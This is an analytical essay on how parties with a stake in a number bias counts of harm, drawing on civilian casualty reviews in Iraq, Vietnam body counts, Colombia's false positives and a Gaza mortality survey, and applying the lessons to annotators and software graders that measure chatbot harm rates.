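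Outside checks sometimes change the official count. In 2025 the US command for Africa reopened its review of a 2018 strike in Somalia after civil society groups sent it information, and accepted that the strike had killed a teenage boy as well as the two civilians it had already acknowledged. Outsiders can also find mistakes. The text on Saada in the Pentagon's report swaps the numbers of dead and injured and gives 47 killed, although the report's table and total use 68.

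### An audit on the ground

The best check on a party that controls the records is to collect evidence independently and compare it with those records. Khan and Gopal (2017) did this for the air war against ISIS in Iraq in *The Uncounted*. They chose three areas that ISIS had held (the centres of two towns, Shura and Qaiyara, and the Aden neighbourhood of Mosul) and visited the sites of all 103 airstrikes from the period of ISIS control. Because they started from bomb damage rather than complaints, their sample included strikes that had harmed no civilians, so they could calculate the share of strikes that did. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS fighters, and checked each reported death with local officials, security forces or health workers.

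About one strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition's own figure was one in 157, or 89 of more than 14,000 strikes. The Iraqi air force had also bombed these areas, so Khan and Gopal gave all 103 locations to US Air Force analysts, who compared them with the coalition's log. Thirty were within 50 metres of a logged strike, and strikes at six of those had together killed at least 21 civilians. Sixty-five were within 600 metres, and strikes at 15 of those had together killed at least 54. The rates are 20 and 23 percent, so the finding does not depend on how strictly one matches the sites. Khan said in Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) that the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths in the full sample.

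The headline claim that the true rate was 31 times the official one is less certain. The coalition's rate covers all of Iraq, including strikes on open country, while all three of Khan and Gopal's areas were built up. The sample is also small. If the 30 strikes were drawn at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 37 percent, although even 10 percent is about 15 times the official rate.

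As journalists, Khan and Gopal had a stake in finding a scandal. They worked with several local guides, including a blacksmith and federal police officers, so that no single guide could steer them. The people they interviewed tended to favour the government, because those were the people the authorities had allowed to return. Gopal also thought the coalition had better informants in this region than in some others, which would make the sample's rate lower than elsewhere.

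### Why the military rejects reports

By the end of 2017 the coalition had received 1,820 reports of possible civilian casualties and found 220 of them credible, with 406 still open, according to CENTCOM. *Combined Joint Task Force*, a monthly report by the coalition's command, CJTF-OIR, defines a casualty report as "non-credible" if the available information does not show that the coalition "more likely than not" caused the death. The label therefore covers true reports with vague locations as well as invented ones.

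The coalition most often rejected reports because it had no record of a strike at that time and place. That reason is good only if the records are complete. The coalition's log put the nearest strike 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, yet Khan and Gopal found a video, uploaded by the coalition itself, of a direct hit on the plant. When they found a similar video of a hit on the town's main bridge, a spokesman explained that the coalition had made several strikes within an hour and logged only one. In 2018 the US rejected a report from the Syrian village of Helo because it had "no strikes" in the area. More than five years later, after an investigation by Human Rights Watch, it accepted that it had killed 12 civilians there, according to Airwars' *U.S. declares its military actions worldwide killed no civilians in 2022*.

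Other rejections came from the way the coalition handled evidence. Piper, Dyke and Varghese (2022), in *Coalition's 'request for information' system in the spotlight*, compared Airwars' correspondence with declassified military files. They found assessments for 70 cases in which the coalition had asked Airwars for details. The coalition accepted three and rejected 67, although in 37 Airwars had supplied exactly what it asked for. In at least 18, the coalition had closed the file before the answer arrived, and nothing suggests it reopened any. The 70 cases were probably harder than average, because the coalition lacked information about them, and Airwars was judging the treatment of its own work. But the New York Times has published the files, so others can check.

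Most assessments ended at a first checklist of yes-or-no questions, on which a single "no" meant rejection. A checklist like this lowers sensitivity even if every assessor is honest. If a real harm has a 90 percent chance of passing each of five independent questions, it has only a 59 percent chance of passing all five.

### Paid annotators

AI companies usually pay strangers to label their data. These annotators rarely gain anything from the total, but they still disagree about what is harmful, often because of who they are. To tell this difference of viewpoint from a stake, one can ask whether a labeler would give a different label if the total no longer affected anyone's interests. If so, the stake is influencing the label. If not, hiding the total or changing the pay will not remove the disagreement, which may be useful for learning who finds what harmful.

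Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, recruited 637 annotators from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each rated about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images on how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. They consistently rated the harm to others higher, but the size of the difference varied between demographic groups. The harm rate therefore depends on which question annotators are asked, and the size of the effect depends on who they are. For one image, of a sleeping man covered in red paint, 28 responses gave violence as the reason for harm and four said it was not harmful.

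Wang and colleagues also concluded that the guidelines influenced which images annotators flagged and how they justified their decisions. They based this partly on comparing the moral language in the annotators' comments with the language in the instructions, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigned different guidelines. The comments were also optional. A third of the annotators left none, while 90 people left more than 20 each, which made up at least 35 percent of the total.

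Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data labeling and found similar effects of identity. In one of those studies, annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. The review also describes how a client's stake can influence labelers who have none of their own. Workers with insecure jobs put the client's wishes ahead of their own judgment because a label the client dislikes can cost them money.

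Guidelines can have the same effect without any threat. Suppose a company wants to report that its chatbot seldom gives dangerous answers. Of 1,000 test answers, 40 contain complete instructions for a crime and 110 contain only some of the steps. Careful annotators will report a rate of 4 percent if the guidelines count only complete instructions as harmful, and 15 percent if they count partial instructions too. The annotators might agree with each other almost perfectly in both cases, so high agreement doesn't show whether the guidelines favour the company.

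The client can also steer labels by choosing the examples, setting the default for unclear cases, and dismissing annotators who give the "wrong" answer to test questions. Increasingly, annotators only check labels suggested by a model, and Munir and colleagues report that people tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more work. If the client's own model makes the suggestions, the model's mistakes can be recorded as human judgments.

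### Splitting roles, blinding and mixed panels

The most direct remedy is to give the jobs of defining harms, collecting evidence, judging cases and paying for the work to different parties. Pentagon rules only partly separate these jobs. Nobody directly involved in a strike may assess it, but a commander or the commander's delegate approves the finding and can return it with "additional guidance" or give the case to another unit. The assessor and the approver may both belong to the command that carried out the strike.

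Giving only one job to an independent group achieves little. Airwars collected evidence independently, but the coalition could close a case before reading that evidence. Whoever pays can also weaken the work without changing any labels. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up the work. Funding that the payer cannot withdraw during the count would help.

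Publishing the count should also be a separate job. In 2015 a coalition strike killed four members of Basim Razzo's family in Mosul. An internal assessment found the case credible within six weeks, but the coalition left the deaths out of its public tally for more than a year. A spokesman called the omission "an administrative oversight".

Blinding means hiding facts that would show a labeler who benefits from each label. Annotators can rate chatbot answers without knowing which company's model wrote them. For airstrikes, one team could judge whether the dead were civilians without knowing whose aircraft dropped the bomb, while another team identified the attacker. This is only partly possible, because the date and place often reveal the attacker. Blinding also doesn't correct slanted guidelines, since blinded labelers will still follow them.

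A mixed panel combines labelers with different stakes or viewpoints. How well it works depends on whether they make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose five labelers decide by majority vote. Three lean towards a low count and catch 60 percent of true harms, while the other two catch 95 percent. If all five make their mistakes independently, the panel catches about 91 percent. But the three who want a low count may well reject the same embarrassing cases. If they always vote together, they outvote the other two and the panel catches only 60 percent, so whoever picks the panel can decide the result by choosing which side has the majority. When labelers have opposing stakes, it is safer to send split votes to someone outside the dispute. When they have differing viewpoints, it is better to publish each group's results than to let the largest group decide the label.

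### Paying for honest labels

Some payment rules reward honesty even when nobody knows the right labels, but paying labelers when they agree fails to do this for rare harms. Suppose a labeler sees a harmful answer and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a second labeler will also report harm. If agreement earns a dollar, the first labeler expects 40 cents for reporting "harmful" and 60 cents for reporting "not harmful", so lying pays better.

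Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, fixes this by treating each label as a forecast of what the second labeler will report. A label of "harmful" becomes a forecast of q = 0.4, and "not harmful" becomes q = 0.1. The labeler then receives, in dollars,

payment = 1 − (x − q)²

where x is 1 if the second labeler reports "harmful" and 0 if not. The payment is highest on average when the forecast matches what the labeler really believes. A labeler who sees harm and reports it expects 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.76. The other expected payments follow in the same way, as long as the second labeler is honest:

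| | Reports "harmful" | Reports "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a harmful answer | 76 cents | 67 cents |
| Sees a harmless answer | 82 cents | 91 cents |

In both rows, a labeler earns 9 cents more by being honest, so an outside interest worth more than 9 cents per label is enough to defeat the rule. If a labeler gains 20 cents from each "not harmful" label, hiding a harm brings in 67 + 20 = 87 cents, against 76 for reporting it. The payments would have to be more than 2.2 times as large for honesty to pay better again. Payments that large might be affordable for annotators with a small stake, but no realistic fee would outweigh an army's interest in avoiding a war-crimes investigation.

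The rule also fails when all the labelers share the stake. If everyone always reports "not harmful", each receives 99 cents per case, even before counting the outside gain, while honest labelers would average about 89. Anyone who reports a harm when the others don't gets only 84 cents. Some later versions subtract the agreement between labels on unrelated cases, so that giving the same answer every time earns nothing. That removes the extra profit from this kind of collusion but not the outside gain.

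The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks labelers for their own label and for a prediction of how many others will choose each label. Labelers earn a bonus if their label turns out more common than people predicted, and a separate reward for accurate predictions. If 30 percent choose "harmful" when the typical prediction was 20 percent, each of them earns log(0.30 / 0.20), or about 0.41 points, and those who chose "not harmful" lose about 0.13. The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so they should expect their honest answer to beat the predictions. Unlike peer prediction, the method doesn't require the organiser to know the probabilities in advance. But the theory assumes that labelers start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have observed, which is doubtful for a panel chosen for its different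 backgrounds. The method is also no better protected than peer prediction when labelers have a large outside gain or a shared stake.

Checking some cases independently can stop a group of labelers from lying together. In the example, a labeler surrounded by liars who reports a harm loses 15 cents of payment and the outside gain of 20 cents, or 35 cents in total. If one case in twenty is checked, the penalty for a false label has to exceed $7 to make honesty worthwhile. The checker needs to be independent of the client, or the penalty just gives labelers another reason to report what the client wants.

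## Testing whether labels have shifted with incentives

Even careful payment rules and separate roles can fail, so anyone who relies on a count needs ways to check afterwards whether a stake in the number has changed the labels. A changing bias is worse than a constant one. If labelers miss 30 percent of harms every year, the count is too low but still shows whether harm is rising. If the share they miss changes from year to year, the trend is wrong too.

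Incentive-driven label drift is a change in how people label similar cases that follows a change in what they gain or lose. The cases must be similar because a total can also change for reasons unrelated to incentives. The harm itself may have become rarer, or the organisation may have announced a new definition, which readers can allow for if they know about it. Tired labelers also make more mistakes, but these depend on how long someone has been working rather than on when a bonus started, so an auditor can look for them by shuffling the order of the cases.

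People also widen a category when its members become rare. In experiments that David Levari and colleagues published in 2018, participants judged whether each dot in a long series was blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. In the dot experiments, neither warning participants nor paying them to stay consistent prevented it. If a chatbot becomes safer, its annotators may start to flag milder answers, which raises the reported harm rate. A company's incentive to report a low rate pushes the rate down, so the two effects can mask each other.

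### Body counts in Vietnam

US commanders in Vietnam could seldom measure progress by captured territory, so they counted enemy dead. The body count was one of more than 180 measures the command collected, according to War on the Rocks. Officers in the field had a strong personal stake in it, because failing to report high counts hurt their chances of promotion, Edwin Moïse writes in *The War in Numbers*. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion there and later led US forces against Iraq, recalled telling callers after a battle that he didn't know the body count and being told to make one up.

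In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general turned political scientist, sent a questionnaire to the 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Frank Jones of the US Army War College reports that 64 percent replied. Of those, 61 percent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio (enemy dead per American dead) a misleading measure of progress. According to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, one general wrote that many commanders had made false reports "to prevent their own relief", meaning their dismissal.

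The generals had little to gain from calling the counts inflated, since the false reports came from their own units. Even if every general who didn't reply thought the counts were accurate, 39 percent of all 173 would still have said they were often inflated. But the survey asked for opinions years later, so it can't show how large the inflation was or when it grew.

Captured weapons give some idea of the size of the error in the body counts. From December 1968 to May 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division fought in the Mekong Delta in an operation called Speedy Express. It reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons, or 14.6 bodies for every weapon. A sergeant in the division explained why weapons were harder to invent than bodies in a letter to the army's chief of staff, which Turse found in the National Archives (*A My Lai a Month*, 2008). He wrote that soldiers had to hand in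 any weapon they reported, so they claimed that the missing weapons had been destroyed by bullets or had fallen into canals, many of which were dry for part of the year.

The army had other explanations. One officer said that the guerrillas died before they could reach their weapons, and a spokesman said that many had no firearms. *Pacification's Deadly Price* (Buckley, 1972) replied that there was overwhelming evidence that nearly all were well armed. A comparison with other units is more persuasive, because a general shortage of guerrilla weapons should have affected those units too. David Hackworth, who commanded one of the division's battalions, wrote that the division had the lowest ratio of captured weapons to enemy dead in Vietnam. Part of the difference may come from the division's heavy use of helicopters at night, since crews in the air can't collect rifles, but they also can't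 easily check whom they have killed.

Hospital records support the same conclusion. During the operation, the civilian hospital in Ben Tre, which served one small area, treated 1,882 civilians for war wounds, 1,431 of them caused by US fire. In March 1969, when the division claimed a record of more than 3,000 enemy dead, the hospital admitted 343 civilians wounded by US fire and 25 wounded by the guerrillas. An American official told Buckley that at least 5,000 of the 10,899 dead counted as enemy were civilians, which would mean that at least 46 percent of the labels were wrong.

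This is better evidence of false labels than of drift, because the pressure for high body counts lasted throughout the large-scale ground war, leaving no period without it to use as a baseline. The false labels also didn't necessarily inflate the total for the whole war. Moïse argues that the Americans never saw most of the communist soldiers they killed, and that these uncounted dead at least roughly balanced the invented ones. The records might therefore have been good enough for estimating the enemy's total losses, but they were useless for counting civilian deaths.

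### False positives in Colombia

Soldiers in Colombia killed civilians so they could report them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these victims "false positives". The soldiers abducted people or lured them to remote places, shot them and put weapons on the bodies. Some of the staging was careless, and one victim had his boots on the wrong feet.

The killings rose steeply after Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002 and stepped up the war against the guerrillas. Soldiers who reported kills could earn money, medals, promotion or time off. One soldier told a UN investigator that a killing earned his unit 15 days of holiday, and that soldiers tried to "earn" time off before important holidays. A secret army directive of November 2005 set cash rewards, with no limit on how many could be paid for low-ranking guerrillas, and let units justify a killing with intelligence gathered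 afterwards. The government ended these incentives after the press revealed in 2008 that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town next to Bogotá.

Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, studied 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. Their figures don't depend on the army's labels because they come from CINEP, a Jesuit research centre that uses newspapers and reports from local clergy. The averages below are per municipality per year. The last row is calculated from the two rows of deaths.

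| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with false positives | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Incidents with real rebels killed | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |
| Civilians killed as false positives | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Real rebels killed | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| False positives as a share of these deaths | 1.7% | 19% | 4% |

False-positive incidents became 13 times as common, while the number of incidents in which real rebels were killed hardly changed. But the army also nearly tripled in size during the decade, and the guerrillas withdrew to more remote areas, so we can't isolate the effect of the incentives from the timing alone.

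The researchers therefore compared places where the incentives should have had different effects. Colonels led some brigades and generals led others. A colonel had more to gain from a high body count, because promotion to general was the hardest step in an army career. Weak courts also made a false report safer. As a measure of weakness, the researchers used the share of complaints against public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned the judiciary. In simplified form, their equation is

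log(1 + incidents) = a × (incentives × share of colonels) + b × (incentives × court weakness) + municipality effect + year effect + controls

The variable "Incentives" is 1 from 2003 to 2008 and 0 otherwise. The municipality effect controls for lasting differences between places, and the year effect for changes across the whole country.

For false positives, a was 0.032 with a standard error of 0.016, and b was 0.159 with a standard error of 0.039. Replacing generals with colonels would add about 0.037 incidents a year to the average municipality's 0.132, an increase of more than a quarter. Colonels led 22 percent of brigades in those years, so the researchers estimate that replacing all of them with generals would have cut false positives by 6 to 7 percent. Reducing court weakness to its lowest level in every municipality would have cut them by about 10 percent. These figures leave out any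 effect the incentives had on all municipalities alike, because the year effect absorbs it. That shared effect was probably much larger.

The data show no increase in real rebels killed where courts were weak, which helps to rule out accidents as the explanation for the civilian deaths. If units could pass off accidental deaths as successes, they would have had more reason to fight where courts were weak. That harder fighting should have killed more real rebels as well as civilians. Neither gap was visible in 2002, and both had disappeared by 2009, although the share of brigades under colonels kept growing.

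Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal. The result for colonels is the weaker of the two. It shrank by 30 to 50 percent when the researchers allowed each municipality its own trend. Colonels also led less than 1 percent of brigades in 2003 and 2004, so the comparison effectively begins in 2005. But testimony supports the result. A subordinate who confessed to 57 false positives said that one colonel set killing goals for his brigade. After a general took over and began to investigate, the brigade's reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

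Colombia's peace tribunal (JEP) checked the army's labels. In a representative sample of 796 combat deaths that 19 units on the Caribbean coast had reported between 2002 and 2008, JEP (2025) found that 604, or 76 percent, were unlawful killings. The sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way, but these units may have been among the worst. When it issued its first sentence in the false-positives case in September 2025, the tribunal also found that institutional incentives and operational pressure had contributed to the killings, according to Comisión Colombiana de Juristas' *Boletin 90*.

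The tribunal's national count shows how a change of definition can look like a change in the harm. In February 2021, JEP put the number of victims at 6,402 (Uninorte, *Asesinatos extrajudiciales*). In April 2026 it raised the figure to 7,837, but it also widened the period from 2002–2008 to 1990–2016 (Dorado Suaza, 2026, *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837*). The tribunal also drew on new evidence, and its president expects the number to keep rising as defendants confess to killings that nobody had investigated.

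Politicians on both sides misread the new total. Gustavo Petro, then president, attributed all 7,837 deaths to Uribe's security policy. Uribe objected that the count covers 18 years when he was not in office (Panza, 2026, *Expresidente Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda*). He is right about the period, but if the earlier figure still holds, 82 percent of the victims died between 2002 and 2008, and he was president for all but the first seven months of that time.

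The rewards in Colombia led soldiers to kill people who would otherwise have lived, so the number of civilian deaths rose along with the share of deaths that were falsely labeled. Correcting the labels afterwards gives a better count but can't undo the killings, so an incentive like this one has to be removed.

### Six tests for drift

The easiest test is to divide the count by a quantity that is hard to fake, which an outsider can often do with published totals. Colombia's official figures fail this test. They imply that the state killed, captured or demobilised more than 50,000 guerrillas between 2002 and 2007, when the guerrillas had about 15,000 members. The guerrillas would have had to replace their whole membership more than twice in six years. But labelers may learn to fake the second quantity too. A ratio of bodies to weapons would have missed the Colombian killings, because soldiers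 bought guns or kept seized ones unrecorded to plant on their victims. A ratio can also change when labeling hasn't, for example if guerrillas run short of rifles.

If the incentive changed on a known date, an auditor can look for a break in the harm rate at that date and compare it with the change in a group whose incentives stayed the same. Suppose a company starts paying one team a bonus for a low harm rate. That team's rate falls from 10.8 to 8.8 percent, while the rate of a team without the bonus falls from 10.5 to 10.1 percent. The bonus lowered the rate by an estimated 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 percentage points. This comparison fails if something else happened to only one team at the same time, and it can miss an incentive that built up slowly. In Colombia, the incentive affected every group to some degree. Generals also wanted high numbers, so comparing them with colonels understates the effect.

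Blind relabeling of an anchor set comes closest to measuring drift directly. The auditor keeps a fixed set of cases, mixes them into the ordinary work at intervals and checks whether they still get the same labels. The harm in those cases can't have changed, so any change must come from the labeling. Labelers who recognise the anchor cases may treat them more carefully than the rest, and an old set won't contain new kinds of harm. If people with a stake in the number chose the original reference labels, the test will also miss any bias that was there from the start. JEP's sample resembles an anchor set, but it wasn't blind, and defendants who admit responsibility receive lighter sentences, so they have a stake too.

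Auditors can also compare labelers with one another, ideally by assigning cases at random. If one labeler flags 6 percent of randomly assigned answers and another flags 11 percent, chance becomes a less likely explanation as the number of answers grows. Auditors should check for differences between interview teams in the same way in a household survey, such as one in Gaza. Differences are harder to interpret without random assignment. One of the Ninth Division's ten infantry battalions captured 40 percent of the weapons the division took, six times the average of the other nine, but it may have met better-armed enemies. Comparing labelers can also miss errors caused by a stake they all share.

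Where a rule requires reporting above some threshold, cases may bunch just below it. Suppose a company scores incidents from 0 to 100 and must report those that score 70 or more. Based on past scores, an auditor expects about 50 incidents between 65 and 69 and 45 between 70 and 74. If the auditor finds 75 and 20 instead, labelers have probably moved about 25 incidents below the threshold. This test needs many cases near the threshold, so it is useless for a law that applies only above 50 deaths. It also doesn't detect labelers who lower a score from 72 to 40, and prevention can look like cheating if staff work harder to contain incidents that are about to become reportable.

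The last test is to look for a fall in one category with a matching rise in the next. If "harmful" answers fall by 200 while "borderline" answers rise by 200, somebody may have moved the boundary, much as the US command proposed to do in 1967 by dropping militias from its estimate of enemy strength. A real improvement can produce the same pattern, because a safer chatbot may give borderline answers where it used to give harmful ones. The test also misses cases that labelers scatter across several categories or delete.

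### A lower rate with the same harm

Suppose a company samples 10,000 chatbot answers for each of two reports, and 10 percent are harmful both times. Its labelers have a specificity of 98 percent throughout. Their sensitivity is 90 percent for the first report but falls to 70 percent for the second, after the company begins to reward low harm rates. The observed rates are

first report: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.108

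second report: 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.088

The company can announce that harmful answers fell by almost a fifth, although nothing about the answers has changed.

The remedy is the formula for working back from an observed rate to the true prevalence, which epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on screening tests for disease. For the second report it gives

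(0.088 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.068 / 0.68 = 0.10

This correction works only with error rates from the same period as the labels. Using the old sensitivity of 90 percent would give 0.068 / 0.88, or 7.7 percent, and wrongly suggest that harm had fallen even further than the company said.

The new error rates have to come from an anchor set, which is itself a sample. Suppose it contains 200 harmful and 500 harmless answers. At the time of the second report, labelers flag 140 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98. Three sources of sampling error then feed into the corrected prevalence p. If J stands for sensitivity + specificity − 1, the approximate variance is

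var(p) = [var(observed rate) + (1 − p)² × var(specificity) + p² × var(sensitivity)] / J²

The variance of each proportion q from a sample of n is q(1 − q)/n. With these numbers, the standard error of p is about 1.04 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 8 to 12 percent. The uncorrected rate has a much narrower interval, 8.2 to 9.4 percent, which doesn't contain the true value.

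Nine in ten answers are harmless, so specificity accounts for 63 percent of the variance even though only sensitivity drifted. The company would therefore gain most from adding harmless answers to the anchor set. With 2,000 of them instead of 500, the interval would narrow to about 8.5 to 11.5 percent.

Detecting the drift takes fewer cases than correcting for it. If labelers flagged 180 of the 200 harmful anchor answers at the first report, the later drop of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With only 20 harmful answers, the margin would be about 24 points, and the auditor couldn't distinguish drift from chance.

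The correction assumes that labelers treat the anchor cases like the live ones. If the harmful anchor answers are unusually obvious and labelers catch 80 percent of them but only 70 percent of the harmful live ones, the formula gives 8.7 percent instead of 10 percent. It gives a negative number when the observed rate is lower than the estimated false alarm rate. The usual practice is then to report zero, but an auditor should also suspect that the estimated specificity is wrong.

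### When a company revises its grader

Many companies now use software to label harmful answers, either a classifier trained for the purpose or a language model that follows a written grading instruction. The people who choose the training examples, write the instruction and decide when to revise it still have a stake in the count, even though the software does not.

An auditor can rerun an old version of a software grader on new answers, whereas the officers of 1968 could not be sent back to recount the dead under different orders. If the company has kept both versions of its grader and both samples of answers, the auditor can run each version on each sample. The next table uses the error rates from the example above, but here the true share of harmful answers falls from 10 to 9 percent.

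| | Answers from the first report | Answers from the second report |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| New grader | 8.8% | 8.1% |

The company would publish rates of 10.8 and then 8.1 percent, a fall of 2.7 points. Switching to the new grader alone lowers the rate on the first set of answers by 2.0 points. With the old grader, the rate falls by only 0.9 points between the two sets, which is close to the true improvement.

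An honest revision can also lower the rate. If a new grader kept its sensitivity of 90 percent and removed every false alarm, the rate on the first set of answers would fall from 10.8 to 9.0 percent. That is almost the same as the drop to 8.8 percent, which came from a grader worse than the old one. Telling the two cases apart requires an anchor set with independently checked labels. The company shouldn't be able to train or tune the new grader on that set, or the grader may do well there and badly on everything else.

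The other tests carry over with small changes. An auditor can compare the company's grader with independent annotators, or with a grader built on another company's model. If the company counts only answers that its grader scores above a cut-off, the auditor can look for answers that the revision moved just below it, and for a matching rise in categories such as "borderline" or "partial". User complaints can serve as the outside quantity, although the company can lower that number too by making its complaint button harder to find.

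It also helps to know whether the company had seen the new harm rate when it chose the revision. If staff tried eight versions of the instruction on the same answers and saw the harm rate for each, they could have picked the version with the lowest rate without writing a slanted rule. Recording the choice and its reasons before anyone sees the new rate would prevent this, as would publishing both graders' results for at least one overlapping period. The overlap requires access to the model used with the old instruction. If the supplier has updated or withdrawn that model, nobody can reproduce the old labels, and the auditor has to rely on whatever anchor results the company saved at the time.

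## Checking a count with a household survey

The tests for drift all use existing labels. A household survey produces new ones, and the official counter has no say in which deaths the researchers accept.

### How a cluster survey works

The researchers first need a sampling frame, a list or map that covers the whole population, such as a census divided into small areas. Visiting 2,000 homes scattered over a war zone would be slow and dangerous, so they pick some of the small areas at random and interview a group of households, called a cluster, in each.

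At each home, the interviewer first draws up a household roster, a list of everyone who lived there on a fixed date before the war, and then asks what has happened to each person. If the first question were "Who in your family has died?", a respondent might name a cousin from another household, and that household could report the same death too.

Researchers give each person on the rosters a weight, the number of people in the population that person represents. If 10,000 people in a sample represent 2 million, the basic weight is 200. Researchers then adjust the weights if the sample differs from the population in a known way, such as by having too few children. The estimated death toll is the sum of the weights of everyone who died.

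A different draw of households would have given a different estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval shows roughly how different:

estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

Sampling households in clusters increases the standard error. One bomb can kill people in several neighbouring homes, so ten neighbours provide less information than ten households from different towns. The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which households are sampled, not for errors that arise when interviewers skip dangerous streets or respondents lie.

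### New people with new stakes

The coalition against ISIS closed some of Airwars' reports without reading them. A government that wants a low toll cannot do that with a survey's cases, but it can still influence the count. It can bar survey teams from the worst-hit areas, and it often supplies the population figures that researchers use to scale up from their sample. A survey also involves people who have their own stake in the number.

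Interviewers want to finish quickly and get home safely. They may choose the houses that are easiest to reach, leave people off the household roster to save time, or make up whole interviews. The researchers have reputations and sometimes political views, and a surprising number attracts more attention.

Survey respondents have the most varied motives for misreporting deaths. *Survey Estimates of Wartime Mortality* (King and Mukaigawara, 2025) lists several. Some respondents may want to hide how much fighting strength their side has lost, or fear punishment by whoever controls the area. Others may hope that a particular answer will bring aid, or want to show that their community has suffered more than its rivals.

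Invented deaths can distort a survey's count more than hidden ones. Suppose 2,000 households have lost 400 people. If 20 typical households hide all their deaths, the count falls by about 4, or 1 percent. If 20 households each invent two deaths, the count rises by 40, or 10 percent. False alarms distort counts of rare harms for the same reason.

King and Mukaigawara prove that the imbalance can be much worse in surveys that ask people about their brothers and sisters. A family with many survivors is more likely to end up in such a sample, so one common method corrects for this by giving each family a weight of siblings divided by survivors. A respondent who falsely claims to be the last survivor of ten siblings reports a death rate of 90 percent and also gets a weight of 10. If 99 other respondents truthfully report no deaths and each get a weight of 1, the estimated death rate is (10 × 0.9)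 / (99 + 10), or 8.3 percent. Without the weights it would be 0.9 percent. (This leaves out a further correction for families with no survivors, whom no interviewer can meet.)

### The Gaza Mortality Survey

Israel says Hamas controls Gaza's Health Ministry, which would give the ministry a stake in a high death toll, and repeatedly accused it of inflating its figures. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, checked those figures with a survey that did not use the ministry's records. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research did the fieldwork between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Khalil Shikaki, who has polled in Gaza and the West Bank for decades, runs the centre, as the Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. He is also an author of the paper, and the centre received payment for the work.

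The survey teams could not enter Northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, where two thirds of the population had lived before the war. Most of these people had fled to Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah, so the teams looked for them there. They chose 200 clusters: 70 in residential areas, 41 in buildings used as shelters and 89 in tent camps. In the shelters and camps, they interviewed only families from the three closed areas. To pick tents, they numbered 100 of them, drew a random number from 1 to 10, and visited every tenth tent starting with that number (Spagat 2025).

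One adult per household listed everyone who had lived together on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began, and said whether each was alive, dead, missing, in prison or elsewhere. The respondent also said whether each death was violent. Of 2,058 eligible households, 58 refused. The other 2,000 listed 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently.

Scaling this up directly gives 393 / 9,729 × 2.23 million, or about 90,100 violent deaths. The published estimate is 75,200, and the next table shows where the difference comes from.

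| Method | Violent deaths |
|---|---|
| Direct scaling to 2.23 million people | 90,100 |
| Smaller US Census Bureau population, newborns included, equal weights | 85,200 |
| Weights adjusted for age, gender and home area | 79,900 |
| Also adjusted for household size, with the largest weights capped | 75,200 |

Age accounts for most of the first adjustment to the weights. Children made up 40 percent of the people in the sample but 49 percent of the population. About 2.4 percent of the children in the sample had died violently, against 4.9 percent of the adults. Applying those rates to 1.07 million children and 1.11 million adults gives about 80,000 deaths. The sample also had too many small households, averaging 4.9 members against 5.5 in the population, and correcting for this lowered the estimate again. Spagat and colleagues thought the households might be smaller because interviewers had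 succeeded in keeping other relatives off the rosters.

The standard error is 5,920, so the interval runs from 63,600 to 86,800. A simple random sample of the same size would have had a standard error of about 4,000. Clustering and weighting reduced the survey's precision to about that of a simple random sample of 4,500 people.

The ministry had reported about 49,090 violent deaths for the same period, 35 percent below the central estimate and well below the bottom of the interval. An estimate from linked lists suggests a similar undercount. When DW covered an earlier version of the study in 2025, the ministry's figure for these months was 45,650. It has since risen, probably because the ministry added more deaths.

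The survey also contradicts much higher estimates of the toll. Spagat and colleagues estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths, of which about 7,700 would have been expected without a war, leaving 8,540 extra deaths (interval 4,540 to 12,500). In one letter, physicians had claimed more than 62,000 deaths from starvation, and another projection put indirect deaths at four times the violent ones. Conditions worsened after the survey, so its low figure for indirect deaths doesn't apply to later in 2025.

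Several gaps in the sample probably make the estimate of violent deaths too low. Nobody could interview a household with no survivors. About a fifth of Gaza's population was still in areas the teams couldn't enter, and Spagat and colleagues calculated that higher mortality there could raise their estimates by 7 to 27 percent. They also treated an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. If all of them had died violently, the total would be 87,400.

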